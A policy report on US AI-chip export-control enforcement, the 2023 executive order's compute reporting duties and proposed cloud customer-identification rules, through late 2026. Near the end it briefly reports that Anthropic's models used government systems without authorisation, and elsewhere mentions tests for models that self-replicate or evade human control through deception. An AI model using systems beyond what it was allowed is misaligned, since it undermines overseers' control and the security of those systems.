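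The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) finds out what happened to an export mainly through end-use checks, in which an officer visits the buyer to see whether the goods are there and being used properly. Its *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2022* records 1,151 checks in 54 countries. The number passed 1,400 in 2024, and the *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2025* records 1,840 in 73 countries. These totals cover all kinds of goods, not only chips. According to Grunewald and Fist, BIS had six officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia in mid-2025.

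End-use checks inside China need Beijing's consent. An official quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024) said China had allowed none for more than two years before October 2022. BIS then announced that it could put a company on the Entity List if it could not check the company within 60 days, and it completed more than 130 checks in the following year. Here BIS got information by threatening a ban, whereas the 2024 scheme mostly describes visibility as supporting enforcement.

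The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counts 174 post-shipment checks for China and Hong Kong in the 2024 fiscal year, or about one for every 10,000 exports. Coverage was better than that ratio suggests, because most exports to China are harmless and BIS picks the riskier ones to check. The findings on follow-up are more damaging, since 99 of 642 checks over five years were still open. BIS had never carried out 23 of those, and half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. Managers learned of the backlog from the audit, partly because the case-tracking software did not flag overdue checks. The Inspector General concluded that BIS had not acted adequately, and BIS accepted both of the audit's recommendations.

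### Penalties and prosecutions

BIS reports that civil and criminal penalties in its cases rose from about $16 million in 2024 to about $324 million in 2025. Kessler and the Commerce Department have both cited the increase as proof of a tougher approach, but penalties in 2024 were low compared with the year before. In 2023 BIS imposed a single penalty of $300 million, which Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export enforcement actions see record penalties, tougher policies* calls the largest of its kind in the agency's history. WorldECR (2024) identifies the penalized company as Seagate and its customer as Huawei.

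The largest recent penalties were for exporting tools used to design and make chips. Applied Materials, an American toolmaker, agreed in February 2026 to pay $252 million, the legal maximum, for exporting chipmaking equipment to a company on the Entity List. Cadence Design Systems agreed in July 2025 to pay $95 million for exporting chip design software and hardware to listed Chinese organisations. Investigators could presumably work from the sellers' own records, since the customers were known.

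For AI chips themselves, prosecutors have mostly charged individuals. The largest case is a March 2026 indictment of three people, including a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro, for conspiring to illegally export $2.5 billion of servers to China. They face up to 20 years in prison if convicted. Epoch notes that the indictment explicitly identifies only $510 million of the servers as having gone to China.

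Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued in April 2026 that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). This is plausible for cases like Applied Materials but less so for smuggling, because many of the people involved are outside American jurisdiction. Smuggling is also lucrative. Grunewald and Fist calculate that the likely profits from three reported smuggling cases were more than double BIS's annual policing budget.

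### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips from 2023 onward, according to press reports cited by Epoch. Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has publicly established what happened to the other roughly 50,000, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

According to a timeline the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) published on 16 November, Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

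The two departments issued the statement because the case had become a political scandal. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang had just resigned from Nvidia after reports of a relationship with a Megaspeed executive. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) relays a New York Times account, based on unnamed officials, that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators in August 2025 and cited Kessler's permission. Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book". House Democrats asked for the records by 1 December. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) notes that the departments' statement alleged no wrongdoing by Nvidia or officials.

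Megaspeed was not on Commerce's trade blacklist on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026), so it was not under a company-specific ban more than two years after Commerce began to investigate. At the start of December there were still no public charges.

The case can also support a more favourable view of the existing system. Investigators noticed Megaspeed without a chip registry and learned from Nvidia's files what it had bought, and Nvidia stopped selling to it before anyone brought charges. BIS also held shipments to the main buyer in the Super Micro case long before the indictment. These two cases account for about 250,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch's list of alleged diversions. If smuggling is that concentrated, investigators might catch most of it using licence files, company due diligence and intelligence,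 at much less cost than tracking every chip.

Relying on the cases the system found weakens this argument, because large schemes are probably easier to notice and investigators cannot say how much they missed. Noticing a suspicious buyer also did not stop the deliveries. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, but Megaspeed probably received most of the missing chips after that, since they seem to be mostly from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which came out only that December. Company due diligence has a mixed record. Epoch quotes a press report that a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company prompted Nvidia staff to visit to make sure the equipment was properly installed.

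### What BIS could not see

Exporters knew their first customers, and licence applications named the intended user, but no general rule required later owners to tell BIS when they resold a chip or moved it to another country. Before November 2026, BIS did not in practice require a licence for most chip sales to Singapore or Malaysia, so it often had no licence file for a buyer like Megaspeed. Foundries had to report some of their orders, but those reports covered chips before they were sold. The January 2025 diffusion framework would have required chip reports twice a year, but only from approved data centres.

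Grunewald and Fist argue that chip companies had little reason to fill this gap. Criminal liability requires a wilful violation. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving that a company knew of a violation, but it was reportedly reluctant to do so. A company therefore gained little by looking further than the law required, and could learn something that made it easier to penalise.

Enforcing the bans thus required knowing whether chips had been resold and where they were, but no separate reporting system supplied this information. BIS had to find it out one investigation at a time, with agents who already had dozens of cases. This also explains why the smuggling estimates are so wide. A government that knew where chips were supposed to be could count the missing ones, but researchers have had to extrapolate from newspaper reports.

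Grunewald and Fist proposed a duty to notify BIS of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip, which would be close to the chip registry in the 2024 scheme. They thought BIS could impose this duty under its existing powers. They also recommended paying whistleblowers, as the US securities regulator does. The November 2026 rule instead requires chip exporters, data centres and foreign foundries to investigate their customers more thoroughly, which leaves most of the information with companies.

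### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify the location of advanced AI chips. The draft allows facility inspections, company attestations or signals from the chip itself, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Attestations would add little to existing due diligence, while a signal from the chip would not depend on its owner's honesty.

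Such a check can work by timing. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with a signature that only it can produce. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives the reply within 10 milliseconds of sending the message, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away and cannot be in mainland China, which is over 2,000 kilometres away. A slow reply proves much less, because networks are often slow, and a chip that stops replying may be in China or switched off. BIS would at least know which chip to ask about and who had bought it.

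In August 2025 Nvidia argued publicly that building kill switches or back doors into chips would create weaknesses hackers could exploit. That objection is stronger against remote shutdown than against a location check, which does not need to disable anything. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about his account.

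By November 2026 Congress was considering adding the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach three export-control bills, probably including the Chip Security Act. The main bill in the package is the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill on 4 December, so location checks were still a proposal.

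## The reporting duties of the 2023 US executive order

BIS could use a location check to learn where an exported chip is, but not what anyone runs on it. The United States had already tried to collect information about use from companies at home. In Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, President Biden directed the Commerce Department to require reports from developers of very large AI models and owners of very large computing clusters. The reporting provisions, in section 4.2, were almost entirely a visibility measure, since nobody needed permission to train a model or build a cluster and officials gained no power to stop either. Commerce carried out one mandatory survey and proposed a permanent rule, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the rule was final.

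### What developers and cluster owners had to report

The order, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), gave Commerce 90 days to impose two duties. The first applied to companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model" or had shown they intended to. Such a model is trained on broad data and has at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It also performs very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons or evading human control through deception.

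These companies had to keep the government informed about:

- training that they were carrying out or planning, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights (its trained parameters), and how they protected those
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous or unwanted behaviour, and what the company had done to make the model safer

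The National Institute of Standards and Technology was supposed to write guidance for the tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. Section 4.2 did not require companies to run these tests, so a company that had run none had no results to report.

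The other duty fell on anyone, including an individual, who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough cluster. The owner had to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power, but not who rented the machines or what ran on them. However, another part of section 4.2 required Commerce to propose rules about foreign customers of American cloud companies.

Commerce could set the size thresholds itself. Until it did, the order's threshold for a model was 10^26 operations in training, or 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA or proteins. The threshold for a cluster was 10^20 operations per second, and it applied to machines in a single data centre linked at more than 100 gigabits per second.

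The biological threshold is one-thousandth of the general one. A thousand H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed would reach it in about three days, so it could have covered developers far smaller than the leading AI companies. However, the order's definition refers to models trained on "broad data", and it is not obvious that a model trained mainly on protein sequences qualifies.

### How big a reportable cluster is

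At the H100's 16-bit speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, the number of chips in a cluster at the threshold is:

10^20 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 101,000

At full speed, this cluster would reach the order's threshold for models in 10^6 seconds, or 11.6 days. At a more realistic 40 per cent of its peak, it would take about 29 days.

Smaller clusters can do the same job more slowly:

| H100s in the cluster | Days to 10^26 operations at full speed | Days at 40% of peak | Must the owner report the cluster? |
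|---|---|---|---|
| About 101,000 | 11.6 | 29 | Yes |
| 50,000 | 23 | 59 | No |
| 25,000 | 47 | 117 | No |

A developer with 25,000 H100s could thus train a reportable model in about four months on a cluster that nobody had to report. The developer would still have to report the model, but the duty to report clusters provided an independent check on developers only at the largest sites.

The table assumes 16-bit arithmetic, but the order did not specify a bit length. An H100 runs about twice as fast at 8 bits, so if the owner counted 8-bit operations, just over 50,000 H100s would reach the threshold. TPP, the measure in the export rules, avoids this ambiguity.

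### The survey of January 2024

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant to ensure that American industry can supply the country's defence. *Statement of Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (Kendler, 2024), from a July 2024 hearing, describes how Commerce used the act. Under Title I, Commerce can put certain orders for industrial goods ahead of others. It did this, or helped other bodies do it, through 59 official actions in 2023. Under Title VII, it studies the health of particular industries. The reporting duties in section 4.2 rested on Title VII and did not use the allocation power in Title I.

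Section 705, in Title VII of the act, lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The president can also have officials inspect records and premises and take sworn testimony. An earlier executive order had delegated this power to Commerce, which passed it on to BIS. BIS already used it to survey industries important to defence, usually about their employment, supply chains, finances and research.

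The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo spoke about it the same day at a Hoover Institution event at Stanford, according to Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024). A tracker of the order kept by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) quotes her as saying that companies would have to share information "every time they train a new large language model". That would be a standing duty, but BIS had sent a single questionnaire, which its *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) later called a pilot.

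The government has published very little about what companies reported. In October 2024 the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) stated that developers of the most powerful systems had notified Commerce of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models, and their large clusters capable of such training. The Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) used nearly the same words. Neither document named a company or gave the number of responses. Stanford HAI could not find out which companies had to comply, and in mid-2024 it still listed the duty as "in progress" in its tracker, although the White House had declared it implemented in January.

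According to the government, companies did report, but nobody outside it can tell how many did or how complete their answers were. BIS sent the survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models, so a company that only owned a large cluster may never have received it.

BIS's later estimates suggest that the survey was mostly about the future. In September 2024 it wrote that the threshold of 10^26 operations was higher than the training compute of "all or virtually all models in use". It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the model and cluster thresholds. The lower limit of zero is odd, because BIS had run a mandatory survey on the subject more than seven months earlier. BIS may have kept the range wide to protect confidential answers, or it may not have known the number.

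### The proposed rule of September 2024

On 11 September 2024 BIS published a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) that would have turned the survey into a regular duty. The rule would have covered American citizens, permanent residents and organisations, including their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. A foreign company training a model abroad would not have had to report.

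BIS kept the order's two main numbers but changed some of the conditions around them:

| | Order's interim thresholds | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations in a training run |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster speed | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20, not counting sparsity |
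| Links between machines | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s |
| Site | A single data centre | No such condition |

Requiring faster links would have excluded some clusters with older networks. Dropping the single-site condition would have covered others, since a company could no longer stay below the threshold by spreading its machines over neighbouring buildings with fast connections. The proposal also defined training broadly enough to include later stages such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to adjust it.

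By the 15th of January, April, July and October each year, a company would have had to email BIS about any training run or cluster above the thresholds in the past quarter, and any it planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent detailed questions on the order's subjects, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. It would have had 14 days to resubmit any answer BIS found incomplete, and seven days to answer follow-up questions. A company that stopped such work would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting.

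A developer that decided in March to start a very large training run in September would have to notify BIS by 15 April. If BIS sent its questions promptly, the answers would arrive about four months before the run began. But a developer that decided on 1 May to start on 1 June would not have to report the run until 15 July. On a cluster at the reporting threshold, running at 40 per cent of peak, the run would have finished two weeks before that date. Companies usually plan runs of this size well ahead, so BIS would probably have learned of most of them in time.

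BIS estimated that all new respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year on the survey. If 15 companies shared that work equally, each would spend about 333 hours, or eight weeks of one employee's time. This is a trivial amount of work for a company with a hundred thousand H100s, even if the true figure is several times higher.

### Objections and replies

The most basic objection was that training compute is a poor proxy for risk, which depends on what a model can do and who uses it. DeepSeek, for example, reported training V3 on 2,048 H800s, which together had about a fiftieth of the computing speed at which a cluster had to be reported. At 40 per cent of peak speed, they would have needed nearly four years to reach 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold for models. An American company could therefore have trained a similar model without meeting either threshold.

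The thresholds only determined who had to answer questions about capabilities and safety tests. Compute is also useful because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. The order's drafters seem to have understood the limits of a single fixed threshold, since they set a lower one for biology and told the Commerce Department to update the numbers regularly.

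That is a reasonable defence of compute as a first filter for the largest projects, but updating the thresholds would not necessarily have helped. BIS expected more companies to cross them over time and suggested that updates might limit how many new ones had to report, which implies raising the thresholds. As training methods improve, however, developers need less compute to reach a given capability, so higher thresholds would miss more of the models that worried the government.

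Secrecy caused two opposite complaints. Companies complained that the reports would put training plans, cluster locations and security measures in one government system, which would be an attractive target for spies. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. Its main assurance was that section 705 forbids officials from publishing such information unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defence. Section 705 does not protect the information from hackers.

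The same confidentiality was a problem for outside researchers and civil society groups because they could not check what companies had reported. IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* recommended adding a voluntary reporting channel for company staff and third parties. BIS could have compared their reports with the companies' official answers. The proposed rule offered little else for comparison, since it relied on written answers from the companies even though the act allows inspections. The Future of Life Institute's *BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* supported the quarterly reports as "a good first step" but argued that a snapshot had limited value without more context.

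Critics also questioned the legal basis for the testing and reporting requirements. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, noted that they rested on a Cold War-era law. Congress wrote that law to keep the country's defences supplied, which has no obvious connection to safety tests on a commercial chatbot.

BIS answered that military manufacturers already used AI in aircraft, signals equipment and cybersecurity software, so the government needed to know how many American companies could build advanced models and whether those models were reliable and secure enough for defence work. BIS said this information would also help it decide whether to stimulate the development of particular models. On this account, visibility would have supported something closer to allocation than to enforcement.

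The reply is convincing for the questions about clusters and training plans, since these are fairly ordinary questions about industrial capacity. It is weaker for tests of self-replication and for a duty that continued as long as a company kept training large models, since the act refers to industry studies. The proposal never became final, so the courts had little occasion to decide the question.

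The order may have made it easier to use the act more forcefully. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later threatened to invoke the act against Anthropic, the legal publication Lawfare judged that he probably meant Title I, which can compel companies to do much more than answer questions. Lawfare argued that Biden's use of Title VII made it harder for Anthropic to claim that the act did not cover AI at all, but that it did not make every demand under the act lawful.

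### The revocation and what remained

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, which also cancelled many of Biden's other orders. BIS had closed comments on the proposed rule three months earlier. After the election, Covington predicted that the new administration would probably halt the rule. BIS does not appear to have finalised or formally withdrawn it, and no company ever had to file a quarterly report.

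The slow process made the reporting duty easier to abandon. BIS took more than ten months after the order to publish a proposal, but it had put its October 2022 chip controls into effect within two weeks of announcing them. If BIS had issued a final rule before the inauguration, the new administration would have had to repeal or suspend it separately.

The revocation cancelled the instruction to collect reports, but the power to collect them came from the act. BIS could in principle send out another survey without a new law while the act was in force, but Congress has to renew the act periodically. Kendler told senators that the authorities Commerce used would expire if Congress did not reauthorise them before 30 September 2025. Lawfare describes an extension through September 2026.

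No general federal duty to report training runs or computing clusters appears to exist in December 2026. The nearest replacement is a voluntary scheme under Trump's Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order asks companies to give the government 30 days to examine certain new models before other trusted partners get access. Officials use a classified benchmarking process to decide which models qualify, based on their cyber capabilities. This avoids using compute as a proxy for risk, but officials can test a model only once it exists, so the scheme gives no warning of planned training. The Congressional Research Service also notes that the scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to take part.

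In October 2026 the administration imposed a different kind of reporting demand. After Anthropic reported that its models had used government systems without authorisation, the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, said companies must disclose and fix security incidents involving their models. According to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), the task force called this a national security obligation but specified no penalties or means of enforcement. Companies report such incidents only after something has gone wrong, and they need not disclose how much compute they have.

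Later that month Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed making companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). The proposal would restore some of the government's knowledge of what happens inside AI companies before they release a model.

The federal reporting duties that do cover compute come from export controls, such as the foundry reports and the lists of remote users in licence applications. They apply to companies that make or export controlled chips. Developers may still face thresholds under state or European law, but an American company that builds a cluster of 100,000 H100s in the United States for its own models does not appear to have to report the cluster's size or purpose to BIS.

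## US proposals to identify foreign cloud customers

Chinese companies that could not legally buy H100 chips could still rent time on them from data centres in places such as Malaysia or Virginia, sending their code and data over the internet and downloading the trained model. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report the ones training large models. The proposal does not appear to have become final. Since November 2026 the government has instead required licences for chips going to foreign data centres that provide a lot of computing power to Chinese companies.

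### The gap in the chip bans

US export controls apply when hardware, software or technical information goes to another country or changes hands there. In January 2009 BIS concluded in an advisory opinion that selling computing capacity over a network fell outside these controls, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The customer receives the results of a calculation, but the machine does not move. This hardly mattered while anyone could buy comparable servers, but after October 2022 a Chinese developer could rent a chip that BIS would almost certainly have refused to let it buy.

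BIS partly closed the gap in 2023, when it restricted chip sales to companies with Chinese parents, wherever the buyer was located. But the restriction applied only to the owner of the data centre, so a Singaporean company with no Chinese parent could buy thousands of chips and rent them all to customers in Shenzhen.

The think tank brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, from IAPS, cites reports that China may be renting 670,000 H100-equivalents, about the same as Epoch's median estimate of all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Most of this renting was apparently legal. IAPS calculates that it would increase China's advanced AI compute by about 60 per cent, which implies a base of roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch's figures imply a base nearer 2 million and an increase of about a third.

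### Two executive orders with different aims

The 2024 proposal began as a measure against hackers. Foreign attackers often rent American servers, use them to steal data or break into infrastructure, and move to new ones before investigators catch up. On 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which required the Commerce Department to propose rules for verifying foreign customers' identities and restricting those who misused the service. The order covered infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which customers rent processing, storage or networking and run their own software on it.

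Commerce asked for comments that September and received 21. It had still not proposed a rule in October 2023, when President Biden's order on AI directed it to add two requirements. Cloud companies would have to report foreign customers who trained certain large models and make their foreign resellers verify identities too.

Commerce combined the two orders in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), published on 29 January, three years after the first order. It relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most American sanctions, rather than the Defense Production Act.

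The proposed duties fell only on American providers and on anyone offering these services from the United States. A foreign company that rented out its own chips in its own country was not covered. The limit was reasonable for a rule about the misuse of American servers, but it left out many of the data centres where Chinese companies could rent AI chips.

### Who the customers were

AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, reproduces the proposed text in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. The rule would have required each provider to have a written customer identification programme and to establish, before opening an account, whether the customer and all its beneficial owners were American. A beneficial owner was anyone who held at least 25 per cent of the customer or exercised substantial control over it. Providers would have had to check every customer to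 find the foreign ones, but the rest of the scheme would not have applied to American customers.

From each foreign customer, the provider had to collect at least:

- name, address, email address and telephone number
- the names of an organisation's beneficial owners and the country under whose laws it was formed
- the means and source of payment
- the places from which the customer would use the service, and the internet addresses and times of each access

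The provider then had to verify the customer's identity, using documents or other methods. It needed a procedure for handling customers it could not verify, including when to refuse, restrict or close an account. These duties extended to free trials. The provider had to keep its records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it.

Providers would have kept their customers' details and sent Commerce an annual certification describing how they verified identities, how many customers they had, how many foreign accounts were still unverified, and which foreign resellers they used. The stated purpose of the records was to help law enforcement agencies that requested them. Visibility would have been limited, because investigators would have known where to ask about a suspicious account but would have had no central list of foreign customers to search.

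A reseller rents capacity from a cloud company and rents it out again, so the cloud company may not know who is using its machines. Commerce has little authority over foreign resellers, so it proposed to make their American suppliers responsible. A supplier would have had to ensure that each foreign reseller ran the same checks, file a yearly certification for the reseller, and give Commerce the reseller's written programme within ten days of a request. If the supplier knew that a reseller had not fixed its failings, it would have had to end the relationship within 30 days. This provision added enforcement to a visibility measure, because the reseller would have lost its compute for breaking the identification rule.

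Commerce could have exempted a provider from most of these duties by approving its programme for detecting and preventing abuse, but the provider would still have had to report large training runs.

### Who was training large models

The second part of the proposal required a provider to report within 15 days when it knew of a transaction that could let a foreign person train a large model with capabilities useful for hacking or disinformation. A foreign reseller also had 15 days to report to its American supplier, which had to pass the report on within 30 days of the transaction.

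Each report would have named the customer and its owners and given the estimated number of operations in the training run, the expected start and end dates, and the type of chip. It would also have described how the customer protected the model's weights, and any security breaches involving weights or source code in the previous four years. The domestic reporting duties covered similar subjects, but under this proposal the cloud company would have had to report on a customer's project rather than its own.

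Commerce gave examples of less obvious cases. An American company that invested in a foreign developer partly by giving it cloud credits had to file a report if it had reason to believe the developer would use them to train such a model. A project could also become reportable after training began, if the model turned out to be more capable than planned.

The proposal left the technical definition of a reportable model to later notices. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* warned that the definition could cover every sufficiently large model. The 2023 order's interim test combined its two domestic thresholds, covering only models that needed more than 10^26 operations and trained on a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second.

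A cloud company does not normally watch what its customers run, which might seem to make this duty unworkable. But its billing records put a ceiling on how much training a customer can have done. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. At the chip's full 16-bit speed, the most it could perform is:

10,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 7.7 × 10^25 operations

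The provider could rule this customer out without looking at any code, even if the chips ran at 8 bits. The ceiling would then be twice as high and above 10^26, but the chips would reach only about 2 × 10^19 operations per second, a fifth of the cluster threshold. The provider would have to ask about a project only if the customer rented a cluster of at least about 50,000 H100s, and very few do.

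### Barring customers

The third part covered enforcement. Through "special measures", the Secretary of Commerce could require American providers to refuse certain foreign customers or impose conditions on their accounts. A measure could apply to a particular person with a pattern of using American cloud services for malicious cyber activity, or of supplying them to people who used them that way. It could also apply to everyone in a foreign jurisdiction where a significant number of people did either, including customers who had done nothing wrong.

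The Secretary would have had to consult other departments, weigh the harm to American providers and legitimate business, and publish a written determination. A determination would have lapsed after 365 days unless Commerce extended it, and providers would not have had to act on it for the first 180. Without an extension, a ban would have bound providers for only about six months, after giving its target six months to move elsewhere. BIS defended its sudden chip controls in 2022 by arguing that delay would let buyers stockpile, and the same argument counts against the 180-day delay.

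The special measures also would not have closed the gap in the chip bans, because the grounds for using them were hacking and similar misuse. A Chinese company that rented 20,000 H100s to train an ordinary chatbot would have had to identify itself to its provider, but Commerce would have had no obvious reason to bar it.

### What commenters objected to

In the proposal, Commerce answered comments on its 2021 request, made before AI was part of the plan. Most commenters who discussed the burden expected the identity checks to be expensive. Providers collected no standard set of customer information at the time and usually asked for little more than an email address and a means of payment. Commerce accepted that some companies would face costs, and proposed letting each provider fit its programme to its size and risks.

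Some commenters thought identity checks would be futile because skilled attackers would get past them. This objection is strong for hackers, who may need only one cheap server and a stolen credit card, but weaker for AI training. Renting 10,000 chips at $2 each per hour costs over $14 million a month, and a customer spending that much has contracts, bank transfers and technical staff in contact with the provider. A determined developer could still use a front company. If the company had five shareholders with 20 per cent each, all of them would fall below the ownership threshold, and the provider would have to work out who was really in control.

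Commenters also warned that the threat of special measures would drive customers to foreign competitors. Commerce responded by requiring the Secretary to consider whether a measure would put American providers at a significant competitive disadvantage. The warning was plausible for ordinary cloud services. For AI chips, it partly supports attaching rules to the chips instead, because a customer that left an American cloud would probably rent Nvidia chips from a foreign one, where only such rules could still apply.

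Some companies worried that the rules might conflict with European and Californian privacy law. Commerce said it had tried to keep the rules consistent with national and international obligations, reasoning that the law either did not protect the information or provided an exemption. Other commenters wanted no providers to be exempt from the rules.

### No final rule

Comments on the proposal closed on 29 April 2024. According to Mondaq (2024), providers would have had a year after a final rule to set up their identification programmes, so even a quick decision would have produced little information before 2025.

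Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, which removed the instruction to collect training reports and to bind foreign resellers. The revocation did not cover his own 2021 order, so Commerce could still have gone ahead with the customer checks and the special measures, but it does not seem to have done so. In March 2025, AGORA still listed the whole rule as proposed, and there is no sign of a final version or a formal withdrawal since then.

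A bill introduced by two members of Congress in June 2026 also suggests that no reporting duty was in force. It would let cloud companies report suspicious customers voluntarily. *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026) states that companies were generally prohibited from giving customer records to the government. The sponsors would have had little reason to propose voluntary reporting if providers already had to file reports.

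### Two bills in Congress

That bill, the Cloud Security Act, would protect a provider that tells Commerce it suspects a customer linked to an American adversary of misusing its service. John Moolenaar, the Republican co-sponsor, said the legislation "will require" companies to verify their users' identities, but the same announcement describes voluntary reporting, so his statement seems to go further than the bill. Voluntary reporting would help a company that was already suspicious but do little about one that preferred not to look. Grunewald and Fist found that chip sellers often had good commercial reasons not to look.

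The Remote Access Security Act, an enforcement measure, would amend the 2018 export control act to let BIS require licences for remote use of controlled items and penalise violations. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026). The bill was still being endorsed by the advocacy group FDD Action (2026) in late June and does not appear to have become law by early December.

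The House and Senate texts differ on which services to cover. The Office of Sen. McCormick (2025) describes the Senate version as applying to people and companies from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea who access controlled items through cloud infrastructure. IAPS considers this too narrow and recommends also covering managed platforms, where the provider runs more of the underlying software, because developers can train models on them too.

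The House version seems to extend to finished software that customers use over the internet, which could allow BIS to control access to AI models as well as chips. In 2026 it was unclear whether existing law let Commerce restrict remote use of a model whose weights stayed in the United States. IAPS notes that the Commerce Secretary had told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence to export or release two of its models to foreign nationals.

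### The licence requirement of November 2026

The administration acted before Congress did. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, took effect on 19 November. The rule originated, unusually, in the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The Commerce Department was under pressure over Megaspeed at the time, and The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had reported that the rule could help the department answer its critics.

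The drafters avoided the 2009 opinion by regulating the chips rather than the rental. Anyone who exports controlled chips, or transfers them within or between foreign countries, needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to certain companies. The companies are those with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau, China or another country under an American arms embargo. The power is significant if it exceeds 12,000,000 TPP. For H100s, the limit is:

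12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips

A data centre can thus provide up to 758 H100s to such companies without triggering the requirement. Morrison Foerster explains that the limit applies across "linked" data centres, which share resources and balance work between them, so an operator cannot avoid it by dividing one networked service among several buildings. The rule also covers later changes of use, so an operator that bought its chips for European customers needs a licence before it reassigns enough of them to Chinese customers to exceed the limit.

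BIS decides applications case by case, with no presumption of denial. Data centres that already provided this much power before the rule have 90 days from the effective date, or until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they may be refused chips in future. The rule also comments on whether some of these earlier services were lawful, and Morrison Foerster calls those statements "contestable".

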